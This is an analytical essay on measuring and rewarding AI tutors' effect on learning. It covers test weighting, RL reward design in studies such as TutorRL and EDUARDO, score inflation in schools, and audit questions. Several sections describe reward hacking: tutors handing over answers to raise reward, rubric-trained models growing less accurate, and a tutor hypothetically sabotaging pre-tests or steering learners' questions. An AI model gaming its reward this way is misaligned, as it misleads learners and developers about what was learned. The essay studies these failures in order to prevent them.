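Exam boards have long dealt with the same problem. A test blueprint states how many questions an exam will have on each topic. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* (Naidoo, 2023) shows how to make one for the surgery section of a family medicine exam. The examiner scores each condition from 1 to 3 for how often doctors see it and from 1 to 4 for how serious it is, then multiplies the two scores. Each condition's share of the total determines its share of the 20 questions.

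Naidoo scores each condition by multiplying its frequency by its seriousness. Gastrointestinal bleeding is common and immediately life-threatening, so it scores 3 × 4 = 12. The scores for all conditions total 163, so its share of the 20 questions is 12/163 × 20 ≈ 1.5, and Naidoo gives it 2. Ingrowing toenails score 2 and get no questions. Aneurysms are just as dangerous as the bleeding, but they are rare and also get none, while male circumcision gets two. Multiplying the two ratings assumes that frequency and seriousness can make up for each other, and examiners may well disagree when a rare condition is deadly.

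Giving every subject area an equal share is also a choice of weights. According to *Absence of item origin bias on a Brazilian interinstitutional Progress Test examination*, nine Brazilian medical schools initially divided their joint exam equally among six areas. After finding an imbalance between the areas and low reliability, they changed to unequal shares, including 28.3% for internal medicine and 16.7% for public health.

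Publishing a blueprint lets outsiders challenge the weights, but it also lets everyone see what they can skip. In *The influence of objectives, learning experiences and examination blueprint*, McLaughlin, Coderre and colleagues (2005) surveyed 81 medical students the day before an exam. About 87% had used the blueprint to prepare, but only 35% had used the course objectives. This probably did little harm, because the exam matched the teaching. Training an AI tutor on Naidoo's blueprint, however, would not reward it for mentioning aneurysms.

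The remedy is to publish the weights but draw the exam questions at random in proportion to them. Ingrowing toenails would then appear in about one exam in four, and aneurysms in about one in two. The tutor could not safely ignore any topic, but it would still spend most of its time on the heavily weighted ones, as it should.

### Penalties for false beliefs

A score that only adds points for knowledge ignores the harm mistakes do. Suppose tutor A teaches its 12 facts correctly but leaves users with a false version of its principle. If a false belief loses as many points as the true one would gain, the tutor's score falls from 18 to 12 − 6 = 6. To apply the penalty, testers have to let people answer "I don't know", so that ignorance isn't counted as error.

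The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident people should be before they answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% when the penalty equals the reward and 75% when the penalty is three times the reward. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* discusses the underlying problem, raised by William James, that a person could hold every truth by believing everything or avoid every error by believing nothing. If the penalty is too high, a tutor would learn to discourage its users from answering.

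Experience with training language models suggests that low penalties are the more immediate danger. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers in which every item had a positive weight. The answers became more complete but less accurate. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes that violating an item that guards against errors should lower an answer's score by at least as much as including more content could raise it. These results concern what a model writes, not what its readers come to believe, but a tutor could also sacrifice accuracy to cover more material.

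Testers can also apply weights when they score people's confidence in claims. *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (Levinstein, 2018) describes a version of the Brier score that multiplies each squared error by the importance of the claim. This version still rewards honest forecasts as long as the weights are fixed.

But importance often depends on other facts. Levinstein gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who nearly lost a Senate election. A loss would have ended his career, and the details of his life would not be worth a five-volume biography. If the weights change with such facts, people can score better by misreporting what they think.

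Consider an invented patient who thinks there is a 10% chance that her mole has grown and is cancerous, a 40% chance that it has grown and is harmless, and a 50% chance that it has done neither. She is 50% sure that it has grown. Suppose her answer about growth counts nine times as much if the mole turns out to be cancerous. Her best answer is then

(9 × 0.1 + 0.4) / (9 × 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 1.3 / 1.8 ≈ 72%

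Levinstein proves that the usual kind of score, which adds up a separate penalty for each belief, cannot vary importance in this way and still make honest reporting the best strategy. Testers should therefore set each claim's weight before they know the outcome, based on how important the claim is likely to be.

### Essentials and diminishing returns

A weighted total also lets trivia make up for a missing essential. Tutor A could drop its only principle, teach six more facts and keep its score of 18. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of trade in a language model trained on medical checklists. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. In a test on the untrained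 model's answers, naming one more medical item added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice subtracted only 0.9.

According to the same paper, changing the weights didn't fix this, but grouping the criteria helped. When a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure, the doctors' score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an answer that fails an essential criterion scores zero. For a course on screening, the essential criterion could be seeing why the leaflet's 90% is wrong. Developers should keep the list of essential criteria short, because a learner who just misses one gets no credit for real progress.

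Diminishing returns, which Hurka applies to truths of the same kind, can also stop one topic from dominating the score. A developer might take the square root of the total points in each topic and add the results. A tutor that earns 16 points in one topic would then score 4, while one that earns 4 points in each of four topics would score 8. The tutor must not be able to redraw the topics, since splitting one topic into four could double its score. Square roots suit a general education better than specialist training, which is meant to go deep into one topic.

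Developers should fix all these choices before training and before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer who prefers tutor A can choose a weight of 3, one who prefers B can choose 6, and both can give plausible reasons. Fixed weights will sometimes prove wrong. The developer can then publish a revised set and use it to score both old and new results.

### Who should set the weights

Letting learners set the weights respects their right to decide what to learn. A patient's questions about her test result are a better guide to what she needs than a professor's idea of a complete education. But an AI can influence what people ask. It can answer simple questions warmly, suggest follow-ups that it handles well, and let difficult subjects drop, until the learner's questions match what the AI is good at. Having learners write down their questions before a session protects against this at first,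 but it works less well for someone who has talked to the same AI every day for a year.

Learners also leave gaps when no AI is involved. In *Development of a competency-based formative progress test with student-generated MCQs*, medical students wrote 207 questions for an exam with 144 places. They filled 118 places, and instructors had to supply questions for the other 26. The students wrote very few questions on scientific skills and too few on communication. Students may avoid a topic because its questions are hard to write, so this is only indirect evidence about what they think is worth knowing.

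Experts can fill such gaps, and they can consult other people. NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, updates its licensing exam by having a panel of practising pharmacists list the skills a new pharmacist needs, and then running a survey. That is a sound basis for a licence, because the public has to rely on the pharmacist, but a weaker one for deciding what an adult should learn in her own time. A tutor trained on expert weights might answer a question about a clinic's opening hours with a lesson on false positives, which is paternalistic even if the lesson is good.

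Experts could reasonably set the essentials where a mistake could hurt the learner or someone else, and learners could set the rest. Mia's mother could then ignore astronomy, but a tutor teaching her about allergies could not earn full marks unless she knew that a trace of peanut is dangerous. Learners should also be able to see the experts' weights and object to them.

Where learners and experts still disagree, developers can calculate the scores with each group's weights. If learners give a principle a weight of 3 and experts give it 6, A leads 15 to 13 on the learners' weights and B leads 22 to 18 on the experts'. If learners gave it 5 instead, B would lead on both, and the developer could choose B without deciding which group was right.

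## Training an AI to raise measured understanding

A developer with a good test and agreed weights can report how much a tutor's users learn and train the tutor on the results. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many behaviours, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards.

For a tutor built on a language model, the behaviour being rewarded is a whole conversation. The current version of the tutor holds several conversations about the same problem, and the developer scores each one. Training then makes the tutor's messages in the above-average conversations more likely and those in the below-average ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated tutor. The reward usually comes once, at the end, so a good question and a careless remark in the same conversation get equal credit, and it takes a great many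 conversations to separate their effects.

### Why people's test results make a poor reward

The scale of training is the main obstacle. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a maths tutor called EDUARDO in steps of 256 conversations, 16 on each of 16 problems. A typical run had 100 steps, or 25,600 conversations, and took 10 to 12 hours because a language model played the student. If real people took a test a week after each session, the rewards for each step would arrive a week later, and the run would last nearly two years. At half an hour per session, learners would spend 12,800 hours with the tutor, many of them with early versions that teach badly.

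People's results are also noisy. In the invented study, 64% of the tutor's users solve the problem a week later. Each person's result is either right or wrong, so it has a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, while a better explanation of one step might raise the chance of success by a few hundredths. A simulated student can take the same test 16 times from the same starting point, and the average of those attempts has a standard error of 0.12. A person's second attempt would benefit from the first. One person also can't learn the same thing for the first time in 16 different conversations, so each conversation would need a different learner, and differences between learners would affect the comparison.

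### Faster substitutes

User ratings arrive immediately, but they favour tutors that hand over answers. Macina and colleagues argue that ordinary assistants already give answers too readily. Developers usually train them to be helpful in each reply, which penalises questions whose value only becomes clear several messages later.

Engagement is just as quick to record, because a company can count minutes, messages or exercises started without asking anyone anything. But in the American reading trials, pupils' reading did not improve even though they read many more stories. A tutor rewarded for minutes could also earn more reward by explaining things slowly.

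A language model can instead judge the teaching by reading the whole conversation. This costs little, and the developer can write criteria for whatever seems important. But *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites evidence that such judges become much less accurate as interactions get longer, and that a reward does the most harm when it is wrong about the behaviour it scores highest. Training makes a tutor produce more of the kinds of conversation that score highest, including any the judge overrates. Confusing bad teaching with terrible teaching does less damage, since both score low.

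A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term signals. To build one, a developer needs past records of what learners did in a session and how they did on a later test. An invented index for the screening problem might be

predicted chance of success in a week = 0.35 + 0.30a + 0.15b

where a is 1 if the learner solved a new problem unaided at the end of the session, b is 1 if the learner explained a step in their own words, and each is otherwise 0. The tutor could receive this number as its reward within seconds. But the index is a fair guide only if the signals go with later success in the same way after training as they did before. In the old records, the learners who explained a step may mostly have been those who understood it. A tutor that got everyone to type out a ready-made explanation would earn the 0.15 without improving anybody's later result.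 The developer would therefore have to keep running delayed tests on the trained tutor's users and re-estimate the weights.

Adak and colleagues describe a simpler, related method that rewards a tutor partly for raising the predicted chance that a student's next answer will be correct. They see a general trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easier for the tutor to learn from but also easier to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect the student's learning more directly but are noisier.

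### TutorRL and the problem with retesting

A simulated student is a language model that plays the learner. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used one to train TutorRL, a small maths tutor. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and they chose problems that it solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own.

After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times, with everything the tutor had written still in view. Language-model judges also checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

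r = s + λ(p − 1)

where s is the share of the student's final answers that were right, p is 1 if all the judges accepted the conversation and 0 if any rejected it, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty.

Suppose that telling the student the answer gives s = 1 but the judges reject the conversation, while patient teaching gives s = 0.6 and the judges accept it. The reward is then 1 − λ for telling and 0.6 for teaching, so telling gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.4. The results on 500 problems kept out of training show the same conflict.

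| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of solution handover, where the tutor gives the learner the answer, either outright or in effect. Tutors trained with low penalties also asked questions like "2+3=?", which left the student almost nothing to work out.

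The success rate falls as the penalty rises, but this doesn't show that the stricter tutors taught less, because some of the 36.2 points came from copying. We can't tell how many from a test taken with the answer in view. Too high a penalty can also leave a student without the direct help they need. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google tutoring model, gave too little direct help. It gave away only 0.9% of solutions but raised the student's success rate by just 4.3 points. They also acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students.

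### How EDUARDO tests its student

Macina and colleagues kept the simulated student but changed the test so that the tutor could no longer raise the score by telling the student the answer. The student now has to solve a problem the tutor never discussed. For example, if the conversation is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The method is the same, but the answer changes from 53 to 50, so copying the old answer fails.

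Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants and then tried to solve each one in a fresh session without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept a variant only if the two answers matched and the student found it about as hard as the original. This left 8,671 pairs of problems.

Before the test, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student can read only its own messages. Those messages are all the student has gained, because nothing in the conversation changes its underlying model.

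Each conversation must also pass two gates, which another language model judges by majority vote. The conversation fails the correctness gate if the tutor makes a false statement, confirms a mistake or never deals with one. It fails the handover gate if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or sets out the whole solution and leaves only the arithmetic. It also fails if the tutor gives away the key step in a question, such as "What do you get if you divide 9 by 108?" in a lesson on screening.

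### The reward formula

The student takes the test 16 times before the conversation and 16 times after it. Write "pre" and "post" for the share of right answers each time. The gain, Δ (delta), is

Δ = (post − pre) / (1 − pre) if post is higher than pre

Δ = post − pre otherwise

An improvement therefore counts as a normalised gain, while a fall counts at face value, which avoids the huge negative scores that normalised gain can produce. The reward is then

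R = Δ × γ if the conversation passes both gates and Δ is above 0

R = Δ if it passes both gates and Δ is 0 or below

R = −0.2 if it fails either gate

The factor γ (gamma) discourages long messages. It is 1 for a message of up to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1 / (1 + ((t − 150) / 150)²) for a longer message of t tokens. A similar rule limits the tutor's hidden reasoning to 512 tokens per message.

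The student solved the problem about 34,034 in 3 of its 16 attempts before any tutoring. Suppose it solves it in 8 of 16 afterwards. Then pre is 0.1875, post is 0.5, and

Δ = 0.3125 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.385

Suppose also that the tutor sent four messages of 75 tokens and one of 300, and kept its hidden reasoning short. The long message is twice the limit, so its factor is 0.5. It contains half of the 600 tokens, so γ = (300 × 1 + 300 × 0.5) / 600 = 0.75. The reward is

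R = 0.385 × 0.75 ≈ 0.29

If the tutor had given away the solution, the reward would have been −0.2, even if the student had then got all 16 attempts right. If the tutor had passed both gates but the student had dropped to 2 right answers, the reward would have been about −0.06, so the tutor is penalized less for a failed attempt at teaching than for giving away the solution.

### What happened without each part

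To find out what each part of the training method does, Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest EDUARDO model with one part removed each time. They gave every version the same test, with a new problem and the tutor's words hidden. They also used a separate scoring model, not used in training, to compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in recorded lessons.

| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handover | Reply scored above the human teacher's |
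|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible in training | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Trained on the original problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates doubled handovers but barely affected the gain. The 95% intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, are nearly the same. The 13% in the third row is misleading because over a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give away an answer. Those messages were empty because the tutor's hidden reasoning had used up the available space.

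The reward doesn't reflect the extra handovers because the simulated student does about equally well whether it works out a solution or copies one. Hiding the tutor's messages leaves the steps that the student copied into its own messages, and those steps help it with the next problem. Without the gates, telling and teaching therefore receive about the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't push a tutor that tends to tell towards teaching. With the gates, a conversation that would have scored 0.24 scores −0.2 if the tutor hands over the solution. Copying a solution and working it out may affect a human learner very differently a week later, but the simulation includes no such delay.

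The gain is a weak guide to teaching in other ways too. TutorRL gave away solutions in 83% of conversations in this test, and the model it started from did so in 93%, yet their students still gained 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. The earlier study reported only 29.3% for the same untrained model, probably in part because the newer judges also count naming the method too early as giving away the solution.

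Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and at one size, so some of the differences could be luck. Even with the full recipe, the smallest model still handed over nearly a third of solutions. The largest model did so in 9% of conversations both before and after training, while its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. On one set of recorded lessons, the share of its replies that beat the human teachers' rose from 82% to 89% after training, but on another it fell from 84% to 82%.

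### Why independent work disappeared

The reward doesn't specify a teaching method, so changes in how the tutor teaches show which methods the reward favours. For the largest model, the share of moves that asked the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% and assigning independent work fell to 0.0%.

Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, for instance by asking a pupil to do the next problem alone. This takes time at first but helps the pupil with many later problems. EDUARDO's training conversations cover one problem each, with the test straight afterwards, so this later benefit can't affect the reward. Training with real learners would have the same problem if the developer still tested them at the end of every session. The developer could instead base the reward on a test at the end of a series of sessions, but it would then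 be harder to tell which of the tutor's many messages had helped.

Instructions can also produce these habits without this training. When Macina and colleagues told the tutors what a benchmark would reward, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 for pushing students to reason rigorously, against 0.67 for the largest EDUARDO model. EDUARDO needed much less hidden reasoning, which makes it cheaper and faster, but a developer who can afford a stronger model may get better results by giving it careful instructions.

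### How much one simulated student can show

EDUARDO's student makes real mistakes, which is an advantage over simulations in which a capable model pretends not to know things. But the student has a very limited memory, no emotions, and none of the misconceptions that children develop as they grow up. It also can't get bored or forget a lesson over time. A tutor trained only with this Llama model may learn to correct the model's typical mistakes rather than people's. Macina and colleagues recommend training with a variety of simulated students.

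In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 people from records of their chess games, English essays or maths answers. Individual records were sparse (half the English learners had written three essays or fewer), so the researchers first trained a general simulator on many people and then adapted it to each person. The chess simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

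The simulators also had to respond to teaching, but the measure of this is less convincing. In chess, they moved to the recommended answer after reading a tutor's guidance 91% of the time, against 72% for GPT-5.4. The target was the correct answer, not what the real player did after similar advice, so a simulator that always accepted good guidance would get full marks, although few real students do that. Yang and colleagues used one of their simulators to train a chess tutor, which human experts rated as more accurate and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They did not test whether anyone learned more chess from their tutor.

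Adak and colleagues point out that a simulated learner can be good enough for one purpose but not another. One that predicts which problems a learner will find hard may still be useless for judging a tutor, because judging a tutor depends on how the learner changes after a hint. To check whether a simulation gets those changes right, a developer would need records of what real learners did after different kinds of help.

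### Rewarding the quality of teaching

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a maths tutor without testing the student. Its simulated student has a list of the ideas needed for a problem, a record of which ones it has mastered, and five traits, such as perseverance and attention. A model first predicts how such a student would react, for example by guessing or asking for help, and then writes the reply. The researchers can therefore vary the student's knowledge and behaviour separately.

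A language-model judge then scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving away answers, adapting to the student and emotional support. An incomplete lesson scores zero on all eight. The method rounds each score to one of five levels, so a lesson rated 0.68 on a quality has no advantage over one rated 0.62. It also puts the eight qualities on a common scale before averaging them, so that the quality whose scores vary most doesn't dominate the training.

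The tutor's average score rose from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. Its score for not giving away answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and its score for getting students to reflect on their own thinking rose from 37.0 to 82.6. A different language model did the final scoring, which guards against quirks of the training judge, but it scored the same eight qualities that the training had rewarded. The result therefore shows that the tutor learned to teach in the style the researchers wanted. Finding out whether that style helps people understand more would require a test with real learners.

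### A tutor that adapted to live students

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, used a reward of this kind in a Dutch tutoring service. Their system learned which of 20 sets of teaching instructions to use for each subject and topic, without retraining the tutor's language model. One set had the tutor act as a supportive coach, and another had it let the student teach the AI. The reward was a score based on 14 yes-or-no features of the conversation, as judged by a language model. The researchers weighted each feature by how strongly it was associated with human-labelled learning outcomes, so the score resembles a surrogate index. They measured engagement separately, as the share of conversations after which a student went on to formal exercises.

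In simulation, the system scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the service's existing instructions. In 656 conversations with 359 high-school students, it had no advantage, scoring 0.565 against 0.569. Students went on to exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the system used its preferred instructions, and after 19.6% with the existing ones. This rose to 28.1% when the system sometimes tried other instructions, but the increase could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear difference in how accurately students did the exercises.

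Students went on to exercises more often after conversations with higher scores. This only weakly supports the score, because motivated students may do better on both counts. The score evidently depends a lot on who the student is. In the simulations, conversations with "motivated" students averaged 0.733 and those with "unmotivated" students 0.544, a gap about four times as large as the one between the new system and the old instructions. The system also came to favour letting students teach the AI when the students were simulated, but moved towards coaching with live students.

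### Personalised practice in Taipei

The best evidence with real learners comes from a system that used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, which was designed not to give away answers. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed easy-to-hard sequence of problems in each module. For the others, the system chose the difficulty of each problem.

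It did this by estimating each student's starting level, learning speed and potential. After each problem, it revised these estimates, using a language model to count the student's serious attempts and rate the student's conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, set the first problem in that sequence and repeated the process. The reward was therefore the student's predicted mastery, and the final exam was not used in training.

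The students took that exam in person, on paper and without devices. Those with personalised practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The design is strong because the comparison group also had an AI tutor and the exam measured what students could do alone at the end of a long course. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. It excludes those who dropped out, those the researchers suspected of cheating, and some others. The two groups lost students at similar rates, but the result may not apply to people who give up early.

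Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised practice spent more time and made more attempts on them. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly the whole gain to this extra effort, although the study did not randomise effort. The system may therefore have worked by increasing engagement, but engagement would still be a bad reward for training an AI.

### Training on a measure, selecting by it or only reporting it

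A developer doesn't have to train on every measure. A measure is most likely to be gamed when a system is trained on it, especially if the system can change a lot. EDUARDO could change every word it wrote, whereas the Dutch system could only choose among 20 sets of instructions that experts had checked, and the Taipei system among four levels of difficulty. The Dutch and Taipei systems had far fewer ways to raise their scores without teaching anyone, but they also couldn't discover a new way to explain something.

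Selecting means training several versions on something else and keeping the one that scores best on the measure. This puts less pressure on the measure than training on it directly, but the winner may still have scored well partly by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good tutors on 100 people each, and 64% of each tutor's users would pass on average. The standard error of each result is 4.8 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 9 points too high by chance. The developer should test the winner again on new people before announcing its score.

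A measure used only for reporting can't influence the tutor, so it gives the fairest picture of what users learn. For a tutor like the invented one, the developer could sensibly train with simulated students and gates against handing over answers, select versions with an immediate, unaided test on people, and report the results of a delayed test with new problems. The delayed test is then a held-out measure, meaning that it plays no part in training or selection. If the developer rejects a version because of its delayed score, the test has become part of selection, and the next report will need new questions and new learners.

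## Checking whether the measure has been gamed

People deciding whether to buy, fund or use an AI tutor will mostly see claims that its users' test scores went up. The table lists six ways such a gain can be false, even when the developer is honest.

| Cause of a false gain | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching to the test's format | Learners pick up tricks that work only on this test | Scores fall when the same problem has a different wording or layout |
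| A depressed pre-test | Learners rush the first test or misread its instructions | People who had no lesson improve almost as much |
| Weak learners dropping out | The people who would have scored badly miss the last test | Fewer people finish than start, and those who leave had lower first scores |
| Recall that fades | Learners repeat what they have just read | The gain shrinks or disappears on a delayed test |
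| Persuasive but false explanations | Learners or markers accept a wrong answer because the tutor argues well for it | Approval and confidence rise, but an independent check finds no more right answers |
| Easy topics crowding out hard ones | The tutor spends its time where scores rise fastest | The total rises while scores on the hard topics stay flat or fall |

A group can show a sizeable gain even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose 40 of 100 learners can solve a screening problem, but 15 of them rush the first test and get it wrong. If those 15 take more care and solve it on the second test, the group's score rises from 25% to 40%, a normalised gain of 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. A tutor that gives the first test itself could learn to cause such errors by wording the instructions confusingly, because a lower starting score leads to a higher reward.

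Suppose instead that all 40 get the first test right, but 20 of the 60 who get it wrong give up before the second. The 80 people left still include the 40 who can solve the problem, so the score rises from 40% to 50% and the gain appears to be 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17.

A rising total score can also hide a decline in one topic. For example, a learner might correctly answer 5 of 10 easy questions and 2 of 10 hard ones before tutoring, then 10 easy ones and 1 hard one afterwards. Her score would rise from 35% to 55% even though she did worse on the hard topic.

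### When schools had to raise their scores

American schools have decades of experience with high-stakes tests. Score inflation is a rise in scores that is larger than the improvement in what pupils know. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the test designer E. F. Lindquist, who warned in 1951 that teachers would treat whatever a widely used test measured as the real goal of their teaching.

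To detect score inflation, researchers compare scores on the test where schools are trying to raise them with scores on an audit test, which covers similar content but which schools have little reason to prepare for. If pupils know more, their scores should rise on both. The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government sponsors.

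The best-known comparison comes from Kentucky, which introduced a test with rewards and penalties for schools in the early 1990s. The legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's frameworks, so the two should have agreed closely. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in fourth- and eighth-grade maths were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state test's reading gains were "bogus".

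Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

NAEP scores can also mislead. Kentucky's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose 5.9 points from 1994 to 1998. But as Lauress Wise explains, schools excluded 8.9% of the sample in 1998, up from 3.9% in 1994. The excluded pupils had disabilities or limited English, so leaving out more of them might by itself have raised the average. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, a researcher estimated the effect from the excluded pupils' state test results and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's pupils do seem to have improved,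 but we can infer little from this about the much larger rise on the state test.

Critics think researchers have overstated score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes cause it, and that a much-cited 1991 study should be discounted because it named neither the school district nor the tests. That study, by Koretz and three colleagues, found third-grade maths scores inflated by half a school year. The objection is fair, but the Kentucky figures don't depend on that study. Koretz accepts that there are few studies of inflation, and that gaps between state tests and NAEP are common but not universal.

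Pressure to raise scores can also do some good. A handbook chapter in *Educational Measurement* (2026) describes a study of Texas high schools in the 1990s. Pupils in schools close to being labelled "low performing" did better on the state exams, were more likely to finish college, and earned more at 25. The effect was negative in higher-performing schools, and the researchers attributed this to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the tests. Both kinds of school were responding to the same tests, so parents could not have told from a rise in scores alone which kind their child attended.

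### Tricks and neglected topics

Coaching, one of two ways Koretz says teaching can inflate scores, means teaching incidental details of the test. For example, one of New York's seventh-grade maths standards was to compare numbers written in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Over four years, four of the five questions on this standard gave pupils four numbers and asked which was largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest raised digit and, if two tied, the one with the larger number in front. Pupils could then answer correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

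Reallocation means spending more time on the topics on the test and less on others that matter. Over four years, New York's eighth-grade test had six questions on an algebra standard about the angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, and none on another standard about representing numerical information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs. Pupils whose teachers noticed this may have understood angles well, but their total scores would have overstated how much algebra they knew.

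An AI tutor could inflate scores in both ways. If every screening problem in its training gave the numbers of sick and healthy people who test positive, the tutor could teach learners to divide the number of sick people by the total. If none of the problems involved patients with symptoms, training would not reward the tutor for mentioning them.

### Audit questions inside the test

A separate audit test is often hard to arrange. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, note that NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year. Pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them, and two tests rarely share a scale. Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit questions inside the main test, where the same pupils answer them on the same day.

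Koretz and Béguin describe content audit questions, which cover important material that the main test leaves out, and style audit questions, which present the main test's material differently. For the screening test, a content question might ask whether the chance is still 1 in 12 for patients with symptoms. A style question might give the original problem in percentages, or as a conversation with a doctor. If learners improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit questions, the likely reason is coaching or reallocation.

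It is hard to decide when to add these audit questions. Designers who include them from the start can measure both kinds of question on one scale before anyone has coached for the test. But they don't yet know which tricks teachers will find, and teachers may learn to recognise the audit questions too. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets in advance and rotating them.

If test designers wait a few years before adding audit questions, they can aim them at tricks that teachers are known to use. But waiting makes it harder to measure how much scores have already been inflated, because designers compare years by repeating some questions, and if pupils have been coached on those, the whole scale shifts. Audit questions added late can still show which schools have the most inflation.

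A developer of an AI tutor can check for gaming more easily because it can keep a record of every lesson. A reviewer can read a sample of the conversations, list the shortcuts the tutor teaches, and write audit questions on which each shortcut fails.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report the first three trials of the idea in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They used maths tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions worked as expected in many cases, even though the trial conditions made inflation harder to detect.

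### Three right answers in a row

*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut, Sungu and Low, shows why it would be a mistake to use several correct answers in a row as a measure of learning, or as a reward. Many learning websites already count a topic as mastered on this basis, so a developer could easily do the same.

In the trial, more than 6,000 pupils in 20 middle schools in Tennessee spent one maths lesson on NUMI, a practice website built for the study. Each pupil was randomly assigned either an AI tutor or only worked solutions. Pupils were also randomly assigned either to get three questions in a row right before moving on or to move on when they liked. About a week later, they took a test of four new questions, two on the topic they had practised and two on another topic.

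Among pupils without the AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who got three right answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Pupils with the rule also completed 4.62 more questions on average than those without it, but got only 1.23 more right. A week later, they did no better on the practised topic.

A rule that keeps pupils answering until they succeed will produce more successes even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a pupil has an even chance of getting each question right and learns nothing as she goes. Her chance of getting three in a row is 12.5% if she answers three questions, but 51% if she answers ten. Pupils who had both the rule and the AI tutor attempted nearly ten questions on average in the first exercise.

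The researchers can't tell how much of the rise came from lucky runs. Some pupils may have understood the topic and forgotten it within a week. The rule also added nearly seven minutes to the first exercise, leaving less time for the second. With only four questions, the later test could have missed a small benefit. A developer who looked only at how often pupils got three in a row would have reported a great success.

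Combining the rule with the AI tutor was somewhat more promising. Among pupils with the rule, 40.2% of those with the AI got the later question on the first exercise right, against 37.0% of those without it. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised.

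Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest the rule may have been "too gameable". Requiring five correct answers in a row would reduce lucky passes but take even longer. They think it may be better to vary the type of question, ask for a short explanation, or check again after a delay before counting a topic as mastered.

### Explanations that persuade without being right

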